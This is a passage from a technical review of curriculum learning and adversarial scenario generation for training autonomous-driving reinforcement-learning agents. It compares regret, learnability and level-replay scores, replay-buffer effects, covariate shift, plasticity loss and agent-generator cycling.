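If the contest reaches an equilibrium, the protagonist's policy minimizes worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that two conditions hold. Some single policy must be able to do this, and the reward gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either group. A driving reward based on progress breaks the second condition. On the 80-metre route, a success earns 80 points and failures earn anything from about 0 to nearly 80. An agent that always crashed after 75 metres would have a regret of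 only 6.

PAIRED's estimate also depends on how good the antagonist is. If the antagonist also fails, a solvable scenario gets a regret of zero, just as AlignADV rejects a scenario that its expert can't handle. But unlike AlignADV's expert, the antagonist keeps learning. A more accurate alternative trains a new policy for every scenario to find its best return, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this requires a lot of computation when learning takes many episodes.

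*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that even with exact regret, learning can stall once the highest-regret scenarios are ones where the agent can't reduce its regret any further. This can happen with the parked van. The best policy for that one scenario brakes before the hidden car appears, but an agent that can't tell this van from any other may never match that policy. The generator keeps choosing the van, and the agent misses practice on scenarios where it could still improve.

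### Learning progress

Another way to avoid hopeless scenarios is to look for places where the agent's results are changing. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, did this with simulated walkers on obstacle tracks. A few numbers, such as the height and spacing of the obstacles, describe each track. After every episode, their method ALP-GMM finds the most similar earlier track and computes the absolute learning progress:

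$$\text{ALP} = |r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|$$

Here $r$ is the total reward of an episode. A track that is impossible or already mastered gives about the same reward each time, so its progress is close to zero. The absolute value means a falling reward also counts, which sends the agent back to tracks it has begun to forget. ALP-GMM groups the latest 250 tracks into clusters and samples most often from those with the highest average progress. It picks one track in five at random, in case progress has become possible elsewhere.

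ALP-GMM was most useful where many tasks were impossible. With a short-legged walker that couldn't manage most tracks, agents trained with ALP-GMM mastered 14.9% of the test tracks, significantly more than agents trained on random tracks. Agents trained on a hand-made curriculum that started with the easiest tracks did better, mastering over 20%.

Luck can look like progress when each result comes from a single episode. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its attempts and isn't improving. Two of its results will still differ half the time, so ALP-GMM will keep selecting that task. Averaging several attempts would reduce this problem but require more episodes.

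### Learnability

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler score called learnability. If the agent succeeds in a scenario with probability $p$, its learnability is $p(1-p)$. Here $p$ is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is how much the agent could still improve. The product is also the variance of the outcome when success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The table compares learnability with $1-p$, the weight AlignADV uses to choose training scenarios from its predicted success rates.

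| Success rate $p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ | AlignADV's weight $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two rules disagree most about scenarios that the agent never survives, which AlignADV trains on most and learnability ignores. Rutherford and colleagues tested both scores on a simulated robot navigating around obstacles. $1-p$ worked as well as learnability when all the scenarios were solvable, but did badly when unsolvable ones were included, because it favoured them. This is why AlignADV needs its expert filter.

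Learnability has the opposite weakness. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* objects that it gives a score of zero to scenarios that are difficult but possible. Using few test drives makes this worse, because an agent with a 10% success rate has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, which makes the scenario look impossible. An expert's drive could distinguish difficult scenarios from impossible ones, since a scenario that the expert survives is worth another try even if the agent has always failed it.

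Learnability is closely related to PAIRED's estimate of regret. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist each succeed with probability $p$ on any attempt, a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and the antagonist gets two attempts. The better of the antagonist's two results averages $1-(1-p)^2$. Subtracting the protagonist's average, $p$, leaves $p(1-p)$, which is the learnability.

Rutherford and colleagues run the current policy on 5,000 random scenarios and keep the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent trains for 50 updates on an even mix of these and new random scenarios, and then the search repeats. This keeps the scores fairly recent, but the method needs many extra episodes and a fast simulator. It also needs outcomes that are clearly successes or failures. For a driving return, they suggest using the variance over repeated attempts instead.

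### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, avoid the extra episodes by scoring a scenario from the agent's latest training episode in it. Many learning algorithms train a value network $V$ alongside the policy to predict the return from each state. Its error at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is positive if the step went better than predicted. For each step, the method adds the later errors to that step's own error at a growing discount:

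$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The score $S$ is the average of $|A_t|$, the size of this sum regardless of its sign, over all steps of the episode.

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. Jiang and colleagues reason that the network soon learns to predict steady success or steady failure, so the errors are large mainly in scenarios the agent is just beginning to solve.

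A high score makes the method choose a scenario more often. It ranks scenarios by score and gives rank 1 a weight of 1, rank 2 a weight of 1/2, rank 3 a weight of 1/3, and so on. A temperature $\beta$ can sharpen or flatten these weights by raising them to the power $1/\beta$. Dividing by their sum gives the probabilities $P_S$. Scores go out of date as the policy changes, so the method mixes in a second distribution, $P_C$, which is proportional to the number of episodes since each scenario's last visit:

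$$P = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

The table gives an example with three scenarios, $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$.

| Scenario | Score | $P_S$ | Episodes since last visit | $P_C$ | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 12 | 54.5% | 5 | 5% | 49.6% |
| Sudden stop | 8 | 27.3% | 10 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Open road | 2 | 18.2% | 85 | 85% | 24.9% |

The agent scored low on the open road 85 episodes ago, but may have become worse there since. The staleness term raises the chance of finding out whether it has from 18% to 25%. One visit replaces the old score, whereas CAT needs five visits to replace all the stored paths for a scenario.

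Other methods keep this sampling rule and change the score. Positive value loss counts only the errors in which the agent did better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has achieved in the scenario and subtracts the value network's average prediction. Both scores are meant to estimate regret.

### Editing the scenarios that score highest

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes new scenarios, whereas Prioritized Level Replay only chooses among existing ones. After the agent trains on a high-scoring maze, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing blocks. The agent then runs through the edited maze without learning from it. If the new maze scores high enough, ACCEL adds it to the collection and can later edit it again.

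ACCEL started from empty rooms and built up complicated mazes this way. Its agents solved nearly all of a set of hand-designed test mazes, while agents trained with Prioritized Level Replay solved less than 80%.

The method assumes that a small edit changes regret only slightly. This would often be true in driving, since a cut-in that comes a tenth of a second earlier is usually a little harder. But once the collision becomes unavoidable, regret drops from near its highest value to zero. The most useful scenarios may therefore be one edit away from useless ones. Running the agent through each edited scenario before training on it can help filter out the useless ones, as long as the two kinds score differently.

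### A score doesn't say how the agent fails

Suppose one agent brakes too late for a cut-in, and another brakes in time but swerves into the next lane. If both crash at the same rate, learnability is the same for both. ACCEL would make the same kinds of random edits for each agent and test which ones helped. CAT could use each agent's stored paths to place the adversary where that agent goes. Methods that keep only scores therefore have to try more scenarios to find a good one.

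But they work in many more settings. CAT needs two paths that can cross on a shared map, but a maze has no opponent to steer into the agent, and a walker can fall over without colliding with anything. Prioritized Level Replay only needs to identify a scenario, reload it and calculate a score from the episode. It also stores very little, so it is practical for collections of tens of thousands of scenarios.

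### Which score works best?

Rutherford and colleagues tested the regret estimates that early comparisons had mostly favoured, using 2,500 scenarios in which a trained robot's success rates ranged evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate, while positive value loss was so noisy that it often ranked mastered scenarios alongside useful ones. Much of the training in earlier methods had therefore gone into things the agent could already do. Choosing scenarios by learnability produced more robust agents in all four of their test environments, and newer systems such as the one in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also use learnability.

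Later results are less favourable to learnability. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) used mazes with a key and a locked door. The agent can ignore the key in most random mazes, but in rare ones the door blocks the only route. Learnability prepared agents poorly for these rare mazes, and Prioritized Level Replay with MaxMC or positive value loss did very badly. Mead and colleagues suggest that a score based only on the final outcome may miss what makes such mazes difficult.

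Mead and colleagues' own score, maximised negative advantage, is calculated over the whole episode and measures how much return the agent lost after it seemed on course for a high one. If a car's value network predicted a total of 75 points halfway along the route and the car crashed with 45, the loss would be 30. With this score, Prioritized Level Replay did better than every other existing method they tested on the key mazes. But a value network can overestimate the return in a hopeless scenario, so they set the score to zero if the agent has never succeeded there. Like learnability, the score therefore misses scenarios that are possible but still unsolved.

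The largest comparison in driving comes from Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*. They tried seven scores with Prioritized Level Replay on recorded Waymo traffic, in a simulator where one policy controls all the vehicles. No score was best at every scale:

- With 1,000 scenarios, most scores worked well, and replay reached a 99% success rate a billion steps before uniform sampling did. The original score from Prioritized Level Replay was only slightly better than uniform sampling.
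- With 10,000 scenarios, MaxMC and a score based on how far the agent's actions differed from the human driver's both cut the steps needed to reach 99% by more than 55%.
- With 80,000 scenarios, learnability cut them by 72%. A simple rule that favoured crowded scenes did equally well, although it had been much slower than replay with 1,000 scenarios.

The original score is probably weak because episodes in the simulator continue after a collision. Each crash adds a large prediction error, so scenes with many crashes score highly whether or not the agent is learning from them. MaxMC avoids this problem and was the most reliable estimate of regret. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) also found it clearly better than positive value loss, both in a version of Prioritized Level Replay and in ACCEL.

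In this comparison, Koprulu and colleagues calculate learnability, $p(1-p)$, with $p$ as the share of vehicles in a scene that reach their goals. Rutherford and colleagues instead calculate $p(1-p)$ separately for each agent and add the results. If a scene has one car that always arrives and one that never does, neither outcome is in doubt, and the per-agent sum is zero. The shared version gives $p = 0.5$ and the maximum score of 0.25. It also favours scenes with few vehicles, since one failure among two cars scores 0.25 and one among 20 scores only about 0.05. Learnability's good result with 80,000 scenarios is therefore weaker evidence for the original measure than it seems.

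How the method uses a score may matter as much as the score itself. Koprulu and colleagues got the best results with temperatures above the usual range of 0.1 to 1, which spread practice over more scenarios. In the example with three scenarios, a temperature of 0.1 would give the cut-in 99.9% of $P_S$, and a temperature of 2 would give it 44%. With hundreds of scenes running in parallel, each update changes the policy a lot, so the ranking is already out of date and is a poor basis for practising one scenario almost exclusively.

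*PACE* (2026) criticizes scores that depend on a value network because they inherit the network's errors, and proposes using the change in the policy's parameters as a more direct sign of learning. None of these comparisons used an adversary like CAT's, which searches for collisions and so produces unsolvable scenarios much more often than recorded traffic does. A score that can't recognize unsolvable scenarios would probably do worse with such an adversary than it did in these tests.

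## What does a moving training distribution do to the learner?

Whichever rule chooses the scenarios, the agent learns from a mixture of ordinary and generated traffic, and the mixture keeps changing. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the distribution of ordinary scenarios, $B_t$ the contents of the trajectory buffer at time $t$, and $p(t)$ the share of episodes that use a generated scenario. The agent's next scenario then comes from

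$$D_t(\phi) = (1-p(t))\,\mathcal{P}(\phi) + p(t)\,\mathcal{G}(\phi \mid B_t)$$

Write $\mathcal{G}_t$ for the generated part. Between time $t$ and a later time $t'$, the mixture changes by

$$D_{t'} - D_t = \underbrace{[p(t') - p(t)]\,(\mathcal{G}_t - \mathcal{P})}_{\text{schedule}} + \underbrace{p(t')\,(\mathcal{G}_{t'} - \mathcal{G}_t)}_{\text{generator follows the agent}}$$

If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the generator replaces a tenth of its scenarios, the schedule moves 10% of the total probability and the generator moves 6%. The generator's contribution is multiplied by $p(t')$, so its adjustments have little effect while generated scenarios are rare. A schedule that starts low therefore limits their effect on the agent early in training, when the agent's behaviour changes fastest and the generator has the most to adjust to.

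The agent also changes its own data by visiting new states. On the 80-metre route, an agent that always crashes after 20 metres never sees the last 60. Once it learns to brake, it collects experience there too, even if the scenario stays the same. This happens in all reinforcement learning, including training on recorded traffic. Adversarial training adds the other two sources of change.

### SAGE's two schedules

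SAGE, the generator with adjustable aggression, increases both the frequency and the intensity of its attacks during training. Nie and colleagues were concerned that frequent, aggressive attacks would destabilize a policy that had barely begun to learn. After each episode, their program makes the next scenario adversarial with probability $p(t)$. They write that $p(t)$ starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.9 halfway through training, but their formula reaches its final value only at the end. Meanwhile, the mixing parameter $\lambda$ gradually moves the traffic model from its realistic version towards its aggressive one, and the weight on danger in choosing among candidate paths rises from 0.5 to 1.

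Both schedules depend only on the number of training steps, so at step 500,000 a slow learner faces traffic as frequent and aggressive as a fast learner does. As future work, Nie and colleagues suggest a schedule that responds to the agent's progress.

### When the data depend on the policy

Performative prediction is the theory of supervised learners that change their own data. For example, a routing app may send so many drivers down a quiet street that its next batch of data shows a busy one. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the theory to policies. Deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an environment $M(\pi)$ whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on $\pi$. In adversarial training, $M(\pi)$ is the traffic that the generator creates against $\pi$.

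Let $V_M(\pi')$ be the expected return of policy $\pi'$ in environment $M$. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces:

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{M(\pi)}(\pi')$$

A performatively stable policy is already optimal for the environment it produces, so retraining on that environment gives the agent no reason to change. A performatively optimal policy instead maximizes $V_{M(\pi)}(\pi)$, which accounts for how the traffic changes with the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier methods aimed only for stable policies, which are not optimal in general.

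Performatively stable and performatively optimal policies coincide if the generator always finds the worst plausible traffic for the agent. $V_{M(\pi)}(\pi)$ is then $\min_f J(\pi, f)$, so a performatively optimal policy solves the max-min problem. A stable policy solves it too, because the policy and its traffic are each the best response to the other. CAT only approximates such a generator, since it looks for probable collisions rather than the lowest return, so a policy could be stable against CAT without solving the max-min problem.

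*Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that repeated retraining with a regularization term reaches a stable policy if the environment changes smoothly, meaning that a small change in the agent's policy causes only a small change in the rewards and transition probabilities. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the next environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. This setting is closer to CAT, whose buffer holds paths from several past versions of the agent.

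*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness condition and lets the learner use a mixture of policies, drawing one at random for each episode. Mandal proves that a suitable algorithm always reaches local stability, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Local stability means that no alternative looks better at the states the current policies visit.

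This can miss large improvements. Overtaking a lorry might pay off only if the car speeds up after changing lanes. If the current policy would brake there, changing lanes looks like a mistake, and the agent never reaches the next lane to learn otherwise. Global stability also counts the states that an alternative policy would reach. Mandal gives an example in which every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount.

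To limit that shortfall, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities stay within a range $\epsilon_P$ whatever the policy. The remaining gap is then at most proportional to $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ is a million, while no return in Mandal's setting can exceed 100. Ignoring constants, the bound is therefore informative only if $\epsilon_P$ is below about 0.0001. A generator that replaces a cut-in with a sudden stop changes the transition probabilities by far more than that, so the theorem guarantees very little for driving.

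### Why hard selection makes the distribution jump

The smoothness condition fails completely if the generator always picks the attack with the lowest estimated return for the agent. Suppose these returns are 0.449 and 0.451 for two attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator picks the first attack. If further training swaps the two returns, all the probability moves to the second attack, although the agent has hardly changed.

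Softmax sampling spreads probability over both attacks. If their returns differ by $\Delta$ and then swap, the probability that moves from one attack to the other is $\tanh(\Delta/2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature.

| Selection | Moved when 0.4 and 0.5 swap | Moved when 0.449 and 0.451 swap |
|---|---|---|
| Worst candidate only | 100% | 100% |
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.01$ | 99.99% | 10% |
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.1$ | 46% | 1% |
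| Softmax, $\tau = 5$ | 1% | 0.02% |

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compared temperatures for ADV-0 and found that 0.1 worked best. At 5, the attacks were little better than random variation. Temperatures near zero also gave worse results, which the paper says is probably because the attacks were too strong for the agent early in training. Sudden jumps in the distribution may also have contributed. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because lowering the temperature makes the attacks stronger and the jumps more abrupt.

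CAT always takes the highest-scoring candidate, so the traffic in a single scenario can change abruptly, but the overall distribution changes slowly. Each of the 400 base scenarios has its own stored paths and changes at a different time, so one episode can change at most 1/400 of the generated traffic. ADV-0 loses some of this protection against sudden shifts when it trains the generator, because one update to the traffic model can change the attacks on every road.

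### Old transitions in the replay buffer

An off-policy agent learns from its replay buffer, whose mixture of scenarios lags behind the current one. Suppose $p$ rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 by the middle of training and then stays there. The next table shows the share of generated scenarios in current training episodes, in a buffer that keeps everything, and in a buffer that keeps only the latest tenth of the full run.

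| Training completed | Current episodes | Buffer that keeps everything | Buffer with the latest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| 75% | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 90% |

These figures assume that all drives are equally long. Drives in generated scenarios end in crashes more often, and if that made them a third shorter, they would supply about 64% of all stored transitions at the end and 86% of the current ones.

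The lag matters because the learning algorithm uses stored transitions to estimate the value of each action. Suppose the car in the next lane cuts in during every generated scenario and never in ordinary traffic, and the agent can't tell in advance whether it will. Holding speed earns 80 points if the other car stays in its lane and 20 if it cuts in, while slowing down earns 60 either way. Slowing down is better once the other car cuts in more than a third of the time. Cut-ins reach that share of the current traffic after 15% of training, but they reach that share of a buffer that keeps everything only after 29%. In a million-step run, the agent would keep holding its speed for about 146,000 steps too long.

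ADV-0 reduces the lag by discarding old transitions, a step missing from SAGE's published training procedure.

Another remedy keeps the old transitions but labels them with their age. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for agents that learn at the same time. They trained teams of three or five soldiers in the video game StarCraft. Each soldier had its own learner, which treated the soldier's teammates as part of the environment. As the teammates improved, the stored transitions increasingly showed them behaving in ways they no longer did.

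Foerster and colleagues first tried importance sampling, which weights each transition by how likely the teammates' actions $u$ are now compared with when they took them:

$$w = \frac{\pi^{\text{now}}(u \mid s)}{\pi^{\text{then}}(u \mid s)}$$

A driving system could do the same with the probability of an attack. In the softmax example, an attack whose probability has fallen from 0.73 to 0.27 would get a weight of 0.37. In StarCraft, however, the weights became very uneven as the soldiers took fewer random actions. Few transitions then contributed much to learning, and the method gave only a small improvement.

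The second method, called a fingerprint, worked better. It adds two numbers to the network's input: the training iteration in which the soldiers recorded the transition, and how often they were choosing random actions at the time. The network can then learn separate values for different stages of training instead of averaging over them. This greatly improved networks without memory. Networks with memory gained less, and not at all in the three-against-three battles, because the course of a battle already revealed how well the teammates were playing.

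A driving agent's value network could receive $p(t)$, $\lambda$ and the step number in the same way. This might help most when the agent has no memory of earlier time steps, though that is an inference from StarCraft. These inputs would make the network accurate only for the current training traffic, which includes an attack in nine out of ten drives at the end of SAGE's schedule.

### Forgetting ordinary driving

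Old transitions can also help the agent retain its ordinary driving skills. At the end of this schedule, ordinary traffic makes up 30% of a buffer that keeps every transition but only 10% of current drives. An agent that rarely practises ordinary driving may get worse at it, because learning to survive attacks changes the network parameters that ordinary driving also uses. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Discarding old transitions reduces the lag in the replay buffer but makes forgetting more likely.

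On-policy agents learn only from their current data, in which 10% of drives are ordinary. ADV-0's PPO agents update after every 4,096 steps, or about 45 full-length drives, of which four or five would be ordinary. SAGE trains on 300 scenes, and in the second half of a million-step run, the agent would see each scene unaltered only about twice if every drive ran its full length. SAGE's final ratio of nine generated scenarios to one ordinary one is nearly the reverse of what Chen and colleagues recommended for VILTA, which was one hard scenario to eight normal ones.

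Nie and colleagues tested for forgetting by running their trained agents on recorded traffic from 70 scenes outside the training set.

| Training traffic | Crashes | Route completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 23% | 72% | 9.03 |
| Fixed rule that blocks the route | 13% | 63% | 6.00 |
| CAT | 18% | 67% | 7.21 |
| SAGE with both schedules | 16% | 77% | 9.27 |

The SAGE paper credits the method's good result to its two schedules. The comparison with CAT can't confirm this, because the two methods also generate different attacks. The paper's ablation tests, which remove or change one part of the system at a time, cover the map rule, the realism penalty and the training loss, but not the schedules.

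The other agents' results don't look much like forgetting either. All three adversarially trained agents crashed less often in ordinary traffic than the agent trained on recorded traffic, whereas an agent that had lost its ordinary driving skills should crash more often. The agents trained with CAT and the fixed rule drove 20% and 34% slower and completed less of their routes, which suggests excess caution. To demonstrate forgetting, researchers would have to show that an agent drove better in ordinary traffic earlier in training than at the end.

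In the ADV-0 experiments, adversarial training did not worsen performance in ordinary traffic. Averaged over six learning algorithms, agents trained on recorded traffic completed 69.2% of their routes and crashed in 20.9% of drives. Agents trained with CAT completed 72.0% and crashed in 18.3%, and agents trained with ADV-0 completed 74.2% and crashed in 15.9%. All the adversarial methods in these experiments used the same schedule for frequency and intensity. That may be one reason CAT's agents completed more of their routes than agents trained on recorded traffic here, but less in the SAGE test. The experiments also differ in the learning algorithms used, since Nie and colleagues trained only TD3 agents.

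### Learning the wrong odds

A cautious agent may have learned exactly the right behaviour for the attack-filled traffic it trained on, without forgetting anything. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The problem affects methods including Prioritized Level Replay.

In the cut-in example, nine out of ten cars cut in by the end of training, so the agent slows down beside every car and earns 60 points. If only one car in 1,000 cuts in on a real road, holding speed would earn 79.94 points on average. The agent therefore gives up an average of about 20 points per drive to guard against a rare cut-in.

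The shift does no harm if the agent can tell which situation it is in. Let $\theta$ be a hidden feature of the scenario, such as whether the other car will cut in, and $h$ everything the agent has observed so far. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\theta \mid h) \propto P(\theta)\,P(h \mid \theta)$$

Training changes $P(\theta)$, the probability of $\theta$ before the agent has observed anything. This probability matters a great deal when the evidence is weak, but not once the observations determine $\theta$. Suppose a car that is about to cut in is five times as likely to drift towards the lane line as one that isn't. After a drift, the chance of a cut-in is 98% in training but 0.5% on the road.

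Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game where the agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points, while a correct banana earns 10. Always eating the banana is the best policy, averaging 3.0 points versus 2.1 for the apple. A version of Prioritized Level Replay that chose levels by regret kept switching the correct fruit, and its agents did worse than agents trained on random levels. The best agents came from a curriculum that controlled the rooms but drew the correct fruit at the true 70/30 odds.

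That solution has a cost when the hidden feature is a rare danger, because the agent then hardly ever practises it. Jiang and colleagues' method SAMPLR tries to keep both the practice and the true odds. They tested it on a racing game with invisible black ice:

1. The curriculum chooses a track, which may have far more ice than usual, and the agent drives on it.
2. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on what it has observed.
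3. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state but redraws the ice at its true odds, given everything that has happened on the drive so far.
4. The agent takes its action in the second simulator and learns from the result there.

The agent therefore reaches the difficult states that the curriculum creates, but learns what would normally happen next. The table shows average returns on Formula 1 tracks. Under normal conditions, about 6% of each track is icy.

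| Training method | Normal ice | 20% ice | 40% ice | 60% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 581 | 332 | 95 | −76 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 543 | 323 | 43 | −115 |
| Prioritized Level Replay, ice at its true odds | 618 | 363 | 75 | −79 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 393 | 195 | −1 |

SAMPLR lost almost no performance under normal conditions and did much better on very icy tracks. Ordinary Prioritized Level Replay had an unexpected bias toward giving the agent too little ice. Ice-free tracks allow much higher returns, so their estimated regret was probably larger. A generator that searches for collisions would probably have the opposite bias and make the agent too cautious.

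SAMPLR requires the true probabilities and a simulator that can return to an exact state. In driving, a traffic model such as DenseTNT could supply the probabilities by resampling the adversary's next movement as if an ordinary driver were making it. But generating new paths at each of 90 steps, at the speed CAT generates them, would add about a minute to every episode.

Some developers might not want the correction. The max-min objective rewards good performance in the worst case, however rare that case is, and they may accept slower driving in exchange for fewer crashes. It is also unclear how much of the caution in adversarially trained drivers comes from learning the wrong odds. CAT's agents drive slowly, which fits this explanation, but unsolvable scenarios could also teach agents to drive slowly.

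### Losing the ability to learn

A moving distribution requires the network to keep learning, but neural networks can lose their ability to learn, called plasticity. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, trace the loss to two mechanisms. The first involves the direction of parameter change that most alters the network's output for each input. If these directions become too similar, the network can't correct its output for one input without also changing it for others. A newly initialized network almost never has this problem. But in reinforcement learning, each round of training starts from the parameters left by the last one, which may no longer be a good starting point.

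The second mechanism involves the replay buffer. If the buffer keeps everything, its contents after $k$ episodes are

$$\mu_k = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mu_{k-1} + \frac{1}{k}\,d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the newest episode's data. The network has already fitted the older data, so the new episode has to supply most of the gradient, apart from any change in the network's own value estimates. But its share is only $1/k$. After 100 episodes, the newest one makes up 1% of the buffer, and after 11,000 it makes up less than 0.01%. A newly discovered weakness would therefore have less and less effect on the agent as training went on. A buffer of fixed size stops the decline, because the new episode's share can't fall below a certain level.

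Wu and colleagues propose sampling recent transitions more often. Each transition gets the weight

$$w_i = \max\!\left(w_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{\text{age}_i}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ sets how quickly the weight declines. This would also reduce the lag in the mixture of ordinary and generated traffic. If the weights declined to zero over the whole run in the schedule above, generated scenarios would make up 83% of the sampled transitions at the end, compared with 70% under uniform sampling. The method improved learning with TD3, SAC and Double DQN (an algorithm for tasks with a limited set of actions) on simulated robots and Atari games. Those benchmarks have no adversary that adapts to the agent.

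Other remedies change the network directly. Wu and colleagues describe two methods that reset some of its neurons. The first, by Sokar and colleagues in 2023, resets inactive neurons. The second, ReGraMa, by Jiashun Liu and colleagues in 2025, chooses which neurons to reset by the size of their gradients.

Such remedies don't always combine well. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks and varied the noise in the agents' observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and more so as observation noise increased. But resetting parts of the network worked better alone than with layer normalization, which keeps the network's internal signals at a steady scale.

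Noise sped up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but could help the network stay adaptable in easier ones. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. If adversarial traffic acts like noise, SAGE's gentle start might protect the network when it is most vulnerable. But the schedule leaves the hardest traffic until later, when the network may already have lost some of its ability to adapt. It is unknown which effect is larger, and adversarial traffic differs from random noise because the adversary responds to the agent.

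An agent can stop improving for reasons other than lost plasticity. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's most difficult noisy tasks, unstable value estimates did more damage than gradual plasticity loss. The best evidence from adversarial driving also concerns stability. In the ADV-0 experiments with training doubled to two million steps, none of the five runs diverged, and the largest gradients were about the same size as with CAT. But a network can train stably while learning very little. A more direct test of plasticity would compare how quickly a trained agent and a new one improve against the same unfamiliar adversary.

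### The case for a moving distribution

Nie and colleagues consider the moving distribution an advantage. They argue that because SAGE keeps changing the traffic, the agent learns to handle a wide range of attacks and doesn't overfit to a few hard but unrealistic ones. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* makes a similar argument for keeping some old transitions. It likens a replay buffer that holds attacks from several versions of the generator to domain randomization, which varies training conditions at random so that the agent learns to cope with all of them.

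The StarCraft results give this argument some support. Even without weights or fingerprints, agents that learned from outdated transitions did better than agents with no replay buffer. Foerster and colleagues explain that agents without a buffer overfitted to their own latest behaviour.

In driving, the closest evidence comes from ADV-0, which found that a generator trained only on the untrained agent's mistakes produced worse agents than one that kept adapting. But the fixed generator's attacks were also a poor match for the agent's later weaknesses, so the test shows the value of following the agent, not of change in itself.

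The effect of a moving distribution is also easy to confuse with the effect of varied scenarios. A researcher could separate them by saving every scenario from a SAGE run and training a second agent on the same scenarios in random order. Both agents would face the same variety of attacks, but only the first would train on a moving distribution. But complete shuffling would also expose the second agent to the most aggressive traffic from the beginning. Shuffling only within each level of intensity, while keeping the original schedules, would avoid this.

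## Does the contest between agent and generator settle down?

The training distribution would stop changing if the agent and the generator reached an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Their contest is roughly a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game always has at least one equilibrium if it has finitely many states and actions, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes, but training may never reach one.

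### Two manoeuvres and no safe choice

Suppose a car must commit to manoeuvre A or B before it can see what another vehicle will do, and the generator can prepare an attack on either one. The car earns 19 points if the attack matches its manoeuvre and 80 if it doesn't.

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the car always picks A, the generator attacks A. The car then does better with B, so the generator switches to attacking B. At the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random with equal probabilities, and the car averages 49.5 points. A car that always makes the same choice can guarantee only 19. A deterministic policy such as TD3's can't play this equilibrium.

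If the car sees the attack early enough to react, a single policy can avoid both attacks and the difficulty disappears. Endless cycling is therefore most likely where the agent has to choose an action before it knows which attack is coming.

### How the buffer affects the cycle

Suppose the generator always attacks whichever manoeuvre the agent used more often in its last $N$ choices, and the agent picks the manoeuvre that was safe against the previous attack. The buffer starts with only A, and the agent first chooses A.

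| Episode | Attack, $N=1$ | Agent, $N=1$ | Attack, $N=5$ | Agent, $N=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A (crash) | A | A (crash) |
| 2 | A | B | A | B |
| 3 | B | B (crash) | A | B |
| 4 | B | A | A | B |
| 5 | A | A (crash) | B | B (crash) |
| 6 | A | B | B | A |
| 7 | B | B (crash) | B | A |
| 8 | B | A | B | A |
| 9 | A | A (crash) | A | A (crash) |

The pattern repeats every four episodes when the buffer stores one choice and every eight when it stores five. For any odd number $N$ of stored choices, the cycle lasts $N+3$ episodes, so a longer buffer lengthens the cycle but never ends it.

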